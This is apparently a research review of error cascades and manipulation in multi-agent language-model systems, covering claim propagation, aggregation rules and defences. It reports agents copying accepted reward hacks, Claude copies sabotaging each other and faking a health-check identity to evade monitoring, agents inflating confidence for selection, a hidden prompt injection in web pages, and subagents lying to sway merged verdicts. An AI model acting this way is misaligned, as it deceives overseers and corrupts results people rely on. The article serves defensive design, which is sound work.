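Without any checks, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors survived to the final report. A single check at the end reduced this to 58.4 per cent, and checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected, so the experiment partly measured the benefit of being able to make corrections. In a separate test, a similar program still flagged 67 per cent of the errors in the reviewer's output.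 An orchestrator that sent a flagged report back for revision would probably leave far fewer than 58.4 per cent of the errors.

Errors became harder to detect as they moved through the pipeline, which is the stronger evidence for checking early. A GPT-4o judge without source documents flagged 72 per cent of them in the researcher's notes and 51 per cent in the final report. The program that compared numbers with reference figures flagged 92 per cent in the notes and 67 per cent in the report. Most of the decline came in the first two handoffs, so Singh and Pawar recommend checking once before the analyst starts calculating and again before the writer turns the results into prose. They found little benefit in a third check.

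### When later agents correct the error

A chain can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on subjects such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers followed individual claims between agents, 35 per cent were corrected and 7 per cent became worse.

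The choice of models accounts for part of this improvement. The published averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. Llama had the lowest error score, so it would probably have improved the final result wherever the errors came from. In a separate comparison of orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, both better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so reading earlier answers seemed to help.

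The agents also lost some correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains, and 11 per cent of the tracked claims disappeared between one agent and the next. An agent can lower its error score by deleting doubtful claims, but this also removes true ones.

The two studies probably got different results because their later agents could check different things. A model may have learned enough about DNA to correct a false statement about it, especially if it can see the original question, but it is unlikely to have memorized a company's exact costs for a particular year. Later agents are likely to correct more errors when they have relevant knowledge or access to the sources, and fewer when the previous agent's message is their only source for a fact.

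### Predicting how far an error will travel

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect of an error from each agent's behaviour. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), compares two runs of the same task, one ordinary and one with a planted error. An observer model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs, with a separate score for each type of error, such as false facts or irrelevant content.

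For each agent, REPA estimates two relationships:

x_in = A · f and x_out = M · x_in.

Here f lists the differences in everything the agent receives, and A describes how they combine into the difference in its whole input, x_in. M describes how much of that difference reaches its output, x_out. The program estimates A and M for each agent separately, then links them in the order the agents run.

Suppose there is only one type of error, and it changes agent 1's input by one unit. Agent 1 passes on 0.8 of the change, and agent 2, which reads agent 1's output, passes on half of that, or 0.4. If agent 3 gives equal weight to both outputs, its input changes by (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. If it passes on 0.9 of this, the final answer changes by 0.54. Making agent 2 more careful can only partly reduce the effect, because agent 3 also reads agent 1 directly.

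Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went directly from the planted error to the final answer. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the set-ups in exactly the right order. The size of the effects was harder to predict, and REPA's average error was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the regression's. On their new benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, which has 1,500 questions in ten subject areas, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

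REPA is therefore better suited to comparing designs than to estimating how often a given design will fail. It predicts changes in what the agents write, which may or may not make the final answer wrong. The observer's scores are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues checked a later version of the scoring against two stronger models, but say that this check doesn't validate the measurements behind the main predictions.

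The accuracy experiments are easier to interpret. A false fact in the input that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving it to a single agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. Correct reports from the other agents can limit the damage when one agent receives an error, but not when every agent does. An orchestrator should therefore check its own task description and any shared documents before it checks each subagent's work.

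REPA can also help locate a faulty agent. An agent's output may look bad only because its input was bad, so the method subtracts the decline that earlier agents explain. When researchers disabled an agent, REPA identified it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for picking the agent with the largest change. Giving retrieved evidence only to an agent that REPA selected used 55 to 60 per cent of the tokens needed to give it to every agent. Compared with giving every agent the evidence, accuracy was 2 points lower on one model, 4 points higher on another, and more than 2 points lower on the third.

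### Following one claim through a network

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim somewhat like an infection. They draw a dependency graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the second receives the first one's output. If agent *i* relies on the claim with probability sᵢ in one round, its probability in the next is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)],

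where the product covers every agent *j* whose output *i* reads. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one source that relies on it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The first term covers agents that keep the claim and the second covers those that newly adopt it.

When few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ > δ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, a number that rises as agents read one another more. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. For a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. If β is 10 per cent, each agent in the fully connected group would have to drop the claim more than 40 per cent of the time to stop it from growing. In the centralised group, 20 per cent would be enough.

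This criterion detects errors that grow through feedback, but it can miss errors that simply pass from one agent to the next. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the criterion never gives a warning. Yet if each agent adopts the claim 92 per cent of the time, the rate Xie and colleagues estimated for layered systems, the claim will get through three handoffs about 78 per cent of the time. They present the criterion as a rough guide rather than a calibrated measure of risk.

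Researchers planted one plausible but false claim in systems built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on it, including in some systems where one agent was assigned to review the work. In centralised systems, the spread depended heavily on where the claim started. A claim planted in the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks tested, while one planted in a worker led to average infection rates of 10 and 16 per cent.

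Xie and colleagues also built a program that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns contradictory claims to the agent, along with the conflicting evidence. All other claims count as unverified. In its fastest mode, the program labels them as uncertain and passes them on. In balanced mode it verifies only those from influential agents, and in strict mode it verifies all of them.

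This table gives averages over three frameworks and several kinds of planted false claims. A usable result is a completed task that doesn't rely on the false claim.

| Method | Runs without the false claim in the result | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message tracing, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
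| Message tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Message tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. In one framework, the fast mode kept one kind of planted claim out of only 58 per cent of the results. The researchers built the knowledge base that the program used for verification, so the program may work less well where no comparable source exists.

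Blocking false claims was essential. When the program screened claims but did not hold back or return the false ones, only 3 per cent of the results were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no defence. This version also used 34,991 tokens, almost five times as many as the undefended system. An orchestrator that attaches warnings to doubtful claims but lets other agents use them may consume most of the tokens that checking requires and get little benefit.

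### Centralised and decentralised designs

The infection experiments suggest that a central agent protects a system from its workers' mistakes but makes the central agent's own mistakes more dangerous. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the designs on ordinary tasks, including web research, financial analysis, planning and programming. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and design with matched computing budgets, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

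In the independent design, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the decentralised design, the agents debated. In the centralised design, an orchestrator checked and combined their work. The hybrid design added some direct messages between agents to the centralised design. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

| Design | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification in the traces | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
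|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the amplification figure of 17.2 from the records of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. The figure also didn't help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the designs.

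*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple calculation for *n* agents that each do a separate part of a task and make an error with probability *p*. If any error ruins the result, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most *np*. With four agents and a 5 per cent error rate, the task fails 18.5 per cent of the time, 3.7 times as often as a single part. If a central agent catches and corrects three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to 4.9 per cent.

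The independent design's final program didn't compare the agents' answers or take a vote, so it couldn't correct their errors. Its poor results therefore aren't evidence against collecting independent reports and merging them with one of the rules described earlier. Logical contradictions appeared in 16.8 per cent of cases under the independent design and 9.1 per cent under the centralised one, which shows the value of comparing the reports.

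Neither of the more connected designs was best for every task. Compared with a single agent, the centralised design scored 81 per cent higher on financial analysis, where agents could study different sources at the same time. It scored 50 per cent lower on a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one. On web research, the decentralised design improved the score by 9 per cent and the centralised one barely changed it. If a task doesn't divide naturally, it may be best for the orchestrator to use one agent, so that errors can't spread between agents.

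### How accepted cheating spreads

Agents can copy each other's methods as well as each other's false claims. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, which marked code as accepted if it had passed.

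Of the agents that saw in this record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In a controlled version, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for one version of GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

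Agents seemed to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it, but seeing the cheat also showed them how to do it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the copying rate fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Catching a bad submission is therefore not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

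Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

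When a verifier wrongly accepts a subagent's work, the harm can spread beyond that one result. Other subagents that can see the accepted work may repeat the trick that got it accepted, and their matching results will look like confirmation to the orchestrator.

### Measures against cascades and their costs

The simplest protection against herding is to collect every subagent's verdict before showing it anyone else's. If each reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, this cuts the error rate of a panel of eleven from about 15.5 to 8 per cent. However, all eleven have to investigate the patch, whereas most reviewers in a herd could copy the answer with almost no work. The subagents also can't correct one another at first, although the orchestrator can let them exchange findings once it has recorded their verdicts.

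If the work must be done in sequence, the orchestrator can pass on evidence instead of verdicts. A reviewer who sees the ten earlier pieces of evidence can weigh them with its own and is right about 92 per cent of the time, the same as an independent vote. This uses more of each reviewer's context, and the last reviewer has to read far more than the first.

Each claim in a chain should keep a record of its source and whether anyone has verified it. A later agent can then compare the $71.2 billion with the filing instead of relying on the writer's prose. Singh and Pawar suggest that structured handoffs like this might keep errors traceable to their source, but they didn't test them. Keeping these records takes tokens and time, as the message-tracing results show, and some agents will still ignore the source they receive.

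Provenance also lets the orchestrator recognise copied claims and count them once. A repeated claim should count again only if it comes with new evidence, such as another test run. This rule can discard real confirmation when a subagent checked a claim but didn't record how. In the earlier example, treating three independent acceptances as copies would make the orchestrator ask a person about a patch it could have merged at once.

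Early checks are most useful just before an agent changes a claim into a form that is harder to verify. Singh and Pawar also recommend checking a claim before an agent stores it in long-term memory, where many later agents may read it. Some checks are unnecessary, since about 39 per cent of their planted errors disappeared from the final report without any. Their early checks also lowered the reports' average score for internal consistency from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of cases where a check caught a false figure, the next agent removed it without adding the correct one. Sending the correct figure and its source along with the rejection should make this less common.

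Frequent checks can also remove true claims. One checking program wrongly rejected only 1 of 266 figures, but a model judge would make more mistakes. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims, and the mistakes are independent, three checks in a row will reject about 14 per cent. An orchestrator with a limited budget can concentrate its checks on the most influential agents, as the balanced mode of message tracing does. That mode used just over half as many tokens as the strict mode and kept the false claim out of almost as many results.

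Finally, the orchestrator should remove rejected work from the shared record instead of only labelling it. This stops other subagents from copying the work, but one of them may waste time on the same failed approach. A short note that names the faulty test and repeats the rule can warn them without showing them the cheat.

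## Can a subagent manipulate the merged result?

A subagent can misreport by accident or because it prefers one merged result to another. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis point out in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2007) that a plain database has no such preference. They expected manipulation to be an even bigger problem with capable artificial agents than with people, because the agents are better at computing which lie would work.

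A subagent's preference can come from its assigned goal. Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different language, but didn't tell them about one another. With several Claude models, the copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript in a health check, so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Any orchestrator relying on that check would have received a false tool report. Newer models often reached a truce, as they did in 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5.

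A reward for being selected can have a similar effect. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed each agent's answer and evidence, then asked again how confident it was. When agents were told that higher confidence would get their answer selected and that selection would be rewarded, their stated confidence rose by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Because the payoffs were explicit, the result doesn't show that agents exaggerate without being offered a reward. Training that rewards a model whenever an orchestrator accepts its work might create the same incentive.

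A subagent can also push the merged result toward what an outsider wants. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to do in Paris today. Three web pages warn of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to ignore everything else. A subagent that obeys those instructions serves the pages' authors, even if its only goal is to answer the question.

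### Lying about the patch

Suppose Reviewer 2 believes that the patch fixes the bug but breaks something else, which is (1,0,0), and cares only about stopping the merge. The other two reviewers report (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) as before. Reviewer 2 can report (0,0,0), falsely denying that the patch fixes the bug. This report looks ordinary because it satisfies the project's rule.

| Merging rule | Result if Reviewer 2 is honest | Result if Reviewer 2 reports (0,0,0) |
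|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | (1,1,1): merge | (0,1,0): refuse |
| Sum of Hamming distances | Tie of (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0): undecided | (0,1,0): refuse |
| Sum of drastic distances | The same tie: undecided | Tie of (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0): undecided |
| Conclusion-based voting | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the sum of Hamming distances (the sum rule), the lie lowers the score of (0,1,0) from 4 to 3, while (0,0,0) scores 4 and the other two results score 5. Under the drastic distance, each of the three reports still matches a different result exactly, so those three results tie. For (0,1,0) to win, Reviewer 2 would have to copy Reviewer 3's report, which would give (0,1,0) two exact matches.

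Reviewer 2 gets the patch refused, but the programmer now reads in the merged result that the patch breaks nothing and fails to fix the bug. Reviewer 2 believes the opposite on both premises, so whether the manipulation succeeded depends on the reviewer's goal.

### Which distance-based rules resist lying?

Belief merging has no record of what a source wants, only of what it believes. Everaere and colleagues therefore assume that a source wants the merged result to agree with its own beliefs, and they measure its satisfaction in three main ways:

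- The weak index is 1 if the merged result is compatible with the source's beliefs, and 0 otherwise.
- The strong index is 1 if the merged result implies everything the source believes, and 0 otherwise.
- The probabilistic index is the share of the selected results that the source considers possible.

A rule is strategy-proof for an index if no source can raise its score on that index by misreporting. In the patch example, Reviewer 2's honest report is one of three tied results, so its scores on the three indices are 1, 0 and 1/3. After the lie, all three scores are 0, so lying helps only a reviewer who cares about the merge and not about the reasons.

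In the paper's main example of a lie that helps the liar, Marie, Alain and Pierre are deciding whether to go to the seaside, the mountains or both, and whether to take a long or short holiday. Marie would accept a long holiday at both, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home. Alain wants a long holiday at the seaside or a short one in the mountains, and Pierre wants a long one at the seaside or a short one at home. The sum rule selects three options, including the long seaside holiday, which Marie doesn't want. If Marie hides that she would accept a long holiday at both, only the short holidays in the mountains and at home remain. Her strong index rises from 0 to 1 and her probabilistic index from 2/3 to 1.

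The lie works because a long holiday with both is only one change away from a long holiday at the seaside. By leaving out the holiday with both, Marie doubles her distance from the seaside option. A subagent could do the same by blaming only the parser when it also considers the cache a possible cause.

Under any distance-based rule, a source never improves its score on these three indices by telling the opposite lie and pretending to know less than it does. An orchestrator worried about manipulation therefore has more reason to ask for evidence when a report rules out possibilities than when it leaves them open.

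| Merging rule | When lying cannot raise a source's score |
|---|---|
| Any rule using the drastic distance | Always, on all three indices |
| Sum of Hamming distances | On all three indices if the source's true beliefs answer every question. On the weak and strong indices, also if there are only two sources and no constraint |
| Leximax with Hamming distances | On the strong index only, and only with two sources, no constraint and complete beliefs |
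| Pooling and keeping what follows from every maximal consistent subset | Always on the weak and strong indices, but not on the probabilistic one |

Leximax is easy to manipulate because it favors compromise results, so a subagent can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a bug can affect file 2 only if it also affects file 1. One subagent believes only file 1 is affected, and another believes both files are. If the subagents report honestly, these two results tie. If the first subagent instead claims that neither file is affected, its real view becomes the compromise and wins outright.

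The drastic distance no longer prevents manipulation if a source also values results close to its own view. Suppose three reviewers return (1,1,1), two return (0,1,0) and one believes (0,0,0). If everyone is honest, (1,1,1) has the most exact matches and the orchestrator merges the patch. The last reviewer can do better by copying (0,1,0), which then ties with (1,1,1) and differs from its true view on one claim rather than three. Everaere and colleagues measure this satisfaction with a fourth index, based on the Hamming distance between the source's beliefs and the nearest selected result. Under this index, neither the sum nor leximax is strategy-proof with either distance, even when only two sources report and both answer every question.

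### Why strategy-proofness conflicts with consistency

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) gives a more general answer. In the paper, a source can manipulate a claim if the merged answer differs from the source's honest answer and some false report would make the two match. Dietrich and List prove that a merging rule that accepts every combination of complete and consistent reports prevents this exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the merged answer on a claim depends only on the sources' answers to that claim, and monotonic if extra support for a claim never turns acceptance into rejection.

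Independence and monotonicity are enough to prevent manipulation. Under independence, lying about other claims does not affect the result on the claim the source cares about. Under monotonicity, lying about that claim can only push the result away from the source's honest answer. The proof of the converse starts with two profiles with the same answers on one claim and switches the reports one at a time from the first profile to the second. If the merged answer on that claim ever changes, the source whose report was just switched could have manipulated it.

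Independence also makes consistent merging difficult. Dietrich and List show that when the claims on an agenda are closely connected, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof, always gives complete and consistent results, and allows every claim to be either accepted or rejected. The patch example meets this condition if the reviewers also vote on whether the project's rule is correct. If the project's rule is fixed, Nehring and Puppe's method of accepting only unanimous claims is also strategy-proof, but it lets any reviewer block any patch. Claim-by-claim majority, supermajority requirements and conclusion-based voting are also strategy-proof, but their results can be contradictory or incomplete.

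Premise-based voting can be strategy-proof, depending on the reviewers' aims. A reviewer who only wants the combined answers on p and q to be right has no reason to lie. A reviewer who cares only about whether the patch is merged does best to accept both premises or deny both. If every reviewer does this, premise-based voting produces the same decision as conclusion-based voting. In the patch example, Reviewers 2 and 3 report (0,0,0), and the orchestrator refuses the merge.

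This could remove the accuracy advantage of premise-based voting. If the eleven reviewers in the earlier example cared only about the verdict and voted accordingly, the chance of accepting a good patch would fall from 85 to 47 per cent, the same as under conclusion-based voting. An orchestrator can reduce this risk by asking each subagent only about the premises, without mentioning the decision that depends on them.

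All these theorems assume that a source's goal is for its honest judgments to prevail, so they offer no protection against a subagent that judges a patch to be good but follows a hidden instruction to stop it. If the orchestrator requires unanimity, one such subagent can block the patch.

### Choosing the questions

Someone who controls the agenda can change the result without any source lying. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) imagines a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although most members disagree. The chair replaces the question of whether prices will rise with two others.

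| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A majority answers yes to each of the new questions, and together the answers imply that prices will rise. In the patch example, whoever writes the form can also determine the outcome, since asking about p and q leads to a merge and asking about r leads to a refusal. When subagents return prose, the model that extracts the claims writes the form, so a subagent can influence the form by choosing which claims to mention.

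Dietrich asks which merging rules would prevent this. To keep an agenda setter from reversing an answer by adding or removing other questions, the rule must be independent. To protect conclusions that all the sources share, it must also respect any agreement the reports imply, even on questions outside the agenda. Dietrich shows that this second requirement is equivalent to always choosing one of the submitted reports.

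Only dictatorships meet both requirements, unless the agenda has at most two questions or its questions form a single scale, such as "fewer than 10 tests fail" and "fewer than 20 tests fail". The average-voter rule meets the second requirement but isn't independent, so adding questions can change which report it selects.

### Submitting the same report twice

A source that can submit several reports may also be able to change the result without lying. If Reviewer 2 starts a copy of itself and both return (1,0,0), the sum rule no longer gives a tie. The result (1,0,0) scores 4 and every other result scores 6, so the orchestrator refuses the merge.

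This weakness follows from Maj, the postulate that defines majority operators. Maj makes sense if each repetition comes from a separate source, but an orchestrator often can't tell whether it does. Ten web pages may repeat the same press release, and a subagent may send its task to five other agents and pass on all their reports.

Copying a report doesn't change the result under the max rule, but a dishonest source can change it with a single extreme report. Methods such as Dawid–Skene can make copying even more effective, since they may treat agreement among copies as evidence of reliability. Counting copies once would prevent this, but a source trying to manipulate the result has a reason to hide where its reports came from.

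### Is a successful lie hard to compute?

Some researchers have hoped that manipulation would be too difficult in practice. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that deciding whether a source can manipulate premise-based voting is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, De Haan (2016) proves the stronger result that, under the sum rule, even checking whether a proposed lie would work can require solving an NP-complete problem. The same holds for bribing other sources and for adding or removing questions.

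These results describe the worst case, as de Haan stresses, and they give little protection on ordinary agendas. In the proof for premise-based voting, the conclusion depends on an arbitrarily complicated formula, and the liar has to find out whether anything satisfies it. The rule for merging a patch is much simpler, with only four permitted reports, so a subagent could try each of them. Even ten unconnected claims allow only 1,024 reports, which a short program could check.

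Under some rules, a subagent also needs to know what the others will report. Under premise-based voting and the sum rule, it doesn't. A reviewer who believes (1,0,0) and only wants to stop the merge can always report (0,0,0), which is at least as effective as the truth whatever the others report. Under the drastic distance, the best lie depends on the other reports. Copying (0,1,0) stops the merge in the original example, but if the other two reviewers had returned (1,1,1) and (1,0,0), honesty would have stopped it and the same lie would have produced a three-way tie. Keeping reports secret until all of them are in therefore gives more protection with the drastic distance than with the sum rule.

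Experiments also suggest that some voting rules are harder to manipulate than others. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. With only limited information about how others would vote, the networks learned to manipulate the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each ranking. They had little success with instant-runoff voting, although an ideal manipulator with full information could often have benefited. The hardest of the eight methods to manipulate were two that compare candidates in pairs.

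Language-model agents also found some rules harder to exploit. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that match agents with partners based on their stated preferences. Under the simple Boston mechanism, agents that misreported their preferences often got a partner they liked better. Under a more complicated procedure, their lies often left them worse off, even when a different lie would have helped. It is unclear from the study whether the agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately. An orchestrator shouldn't rely on either mistake, since a more capable model, or one that can run the procedure as a program, could test possible lies before submitting one.

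### Recognising a liar

If the rule can't prevent lying, the orchestrator can try to identify the liar. Anthropic tested this in the experiment with four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. In each episode, the listening agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, without being warned that a scout may be unreliable.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores the lying scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Route decisions became less accurate as the scout lied more often, but the models differed greatly. Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to about 0.62 at high lying rates. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and detecting the liar perfectly.

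The scouts followed a script, which made the liar easier to catch than a strategic one would be. It lied at the same rate even where other scouts could see the same thing. A subagent that wants to influence one important decision could report honestly until then, or lie only about something no other subagent has examined, and its history of contradictions would not expose it in time.

A more suspicious orchestrator may reject honest reports, because an honest dissenter can look just like a liar. Suppose three subagents report that a patch is safe, and a fourth reports a failure in a configuration that only it tested. A policy of ignoring any source contradicted by two others would discard the fourth report, although it may contain the only evidence that matters. Similarly, the groups in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment usually failed when the best choice depended on facts that only one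 member knew. Anthropic concludes that simply turning suspicion up helps against liars but makes honest dissenters easier to dismiss, and turning it down does the opposite.

Better judgement can improve both. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models in the hidden-profile experiment and also resisted the lying scout. Anthropic compares the problem with human institutions that make trust conditional, such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. An orchestrator can likewise treat a lone objection as a reason to check rather than as a vote. Rerunning the failing configuration would support an honest dissenter and expose a liar.

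### Making honesty pay

Another approach changes what a source gains from its report. Jiang and colleagues designed a method for web summaries that rewards accurate pages by including them and leaves out unreliable ones. To score a page, a language model drafts a summary from all the other pages and splits it into claims, so the page can't affect which claims it is judged on. The model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.

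A page gains points for agreeing with another page on the same claim and loses points for agreeing on unrelated claims. The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on the facts. Suppose half the claims are true and two pages are each independently right 80 per cent of the time. They agree 68 per cent of the time on the same claim and 50 per cent of the time on different claims, so their expected score is 0.18. A page that supports every claim agrees with the others 50 per cent of the time in both cases and scores 0.

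Jiang and colleagues prove that honest reporting gives a page the highest expected score if the pages' errors are independent and the other pages are informative on average. They also report better factual accuracy and resistance to manipulation in tests. But copied pages break the independence assumption. Suppose three of the independent pages above are scored alongside three copies of a page whose answers are unrelated to the truth. The copies agree with each other on every claim, so each pair of copies scores 0.5. Averaged over its five peers, a copy scores 0.20 and an honest page 0.07, so the system would remove the honest pages first.

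Zhou and colleagues instead reward agents for stating their confidence honestly. They begin with a standard scoring rule under which an agent expects to do best by reporting its true confidence. If it exaggerates by d, it loses an average of ηd², where η is the weight of the score. This isn't enough if confidence also determines which answers the orchestrator selects. When selection is worth b, an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating whenever

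b > ηd².

With η = 1 and b = 0.04, every agent less than 0.2 below the cutoff has a reason to exaggerate. In the experiment, adding the score reduced the average exaggeration from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

The remedy is to subtract the value of being selected from the agent's reward. The full mechanism also deducts the value lost when the agent displaces others, and it verifies only a random sample of answers. Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is then the single best strategy if the agents maximise their expected reward in each round and the system knows exactly what selection is worth to them.

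One test of this used agents that could look up the expected reward for each possible report. With the scoring rule alone, the agents' reports differed from their original confidence by an average of 0.325, and 75.3 per cent crossed the cutoff. Subtracting the value of selection reduced these figures to 0.007 and 2.1 per cent. The full mechanism gave 0.014 and 0.8 per cent, so the simple subtraction accounted for most of the reduction.

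The orchestrator can subtract only the benefits it knows about. If a web page's author gains from a false report, or a subagent has a hidden goal, the incentive to lie remains. Near the cutoff, even a small unknown benefit can make exaggeration worthwhile again.
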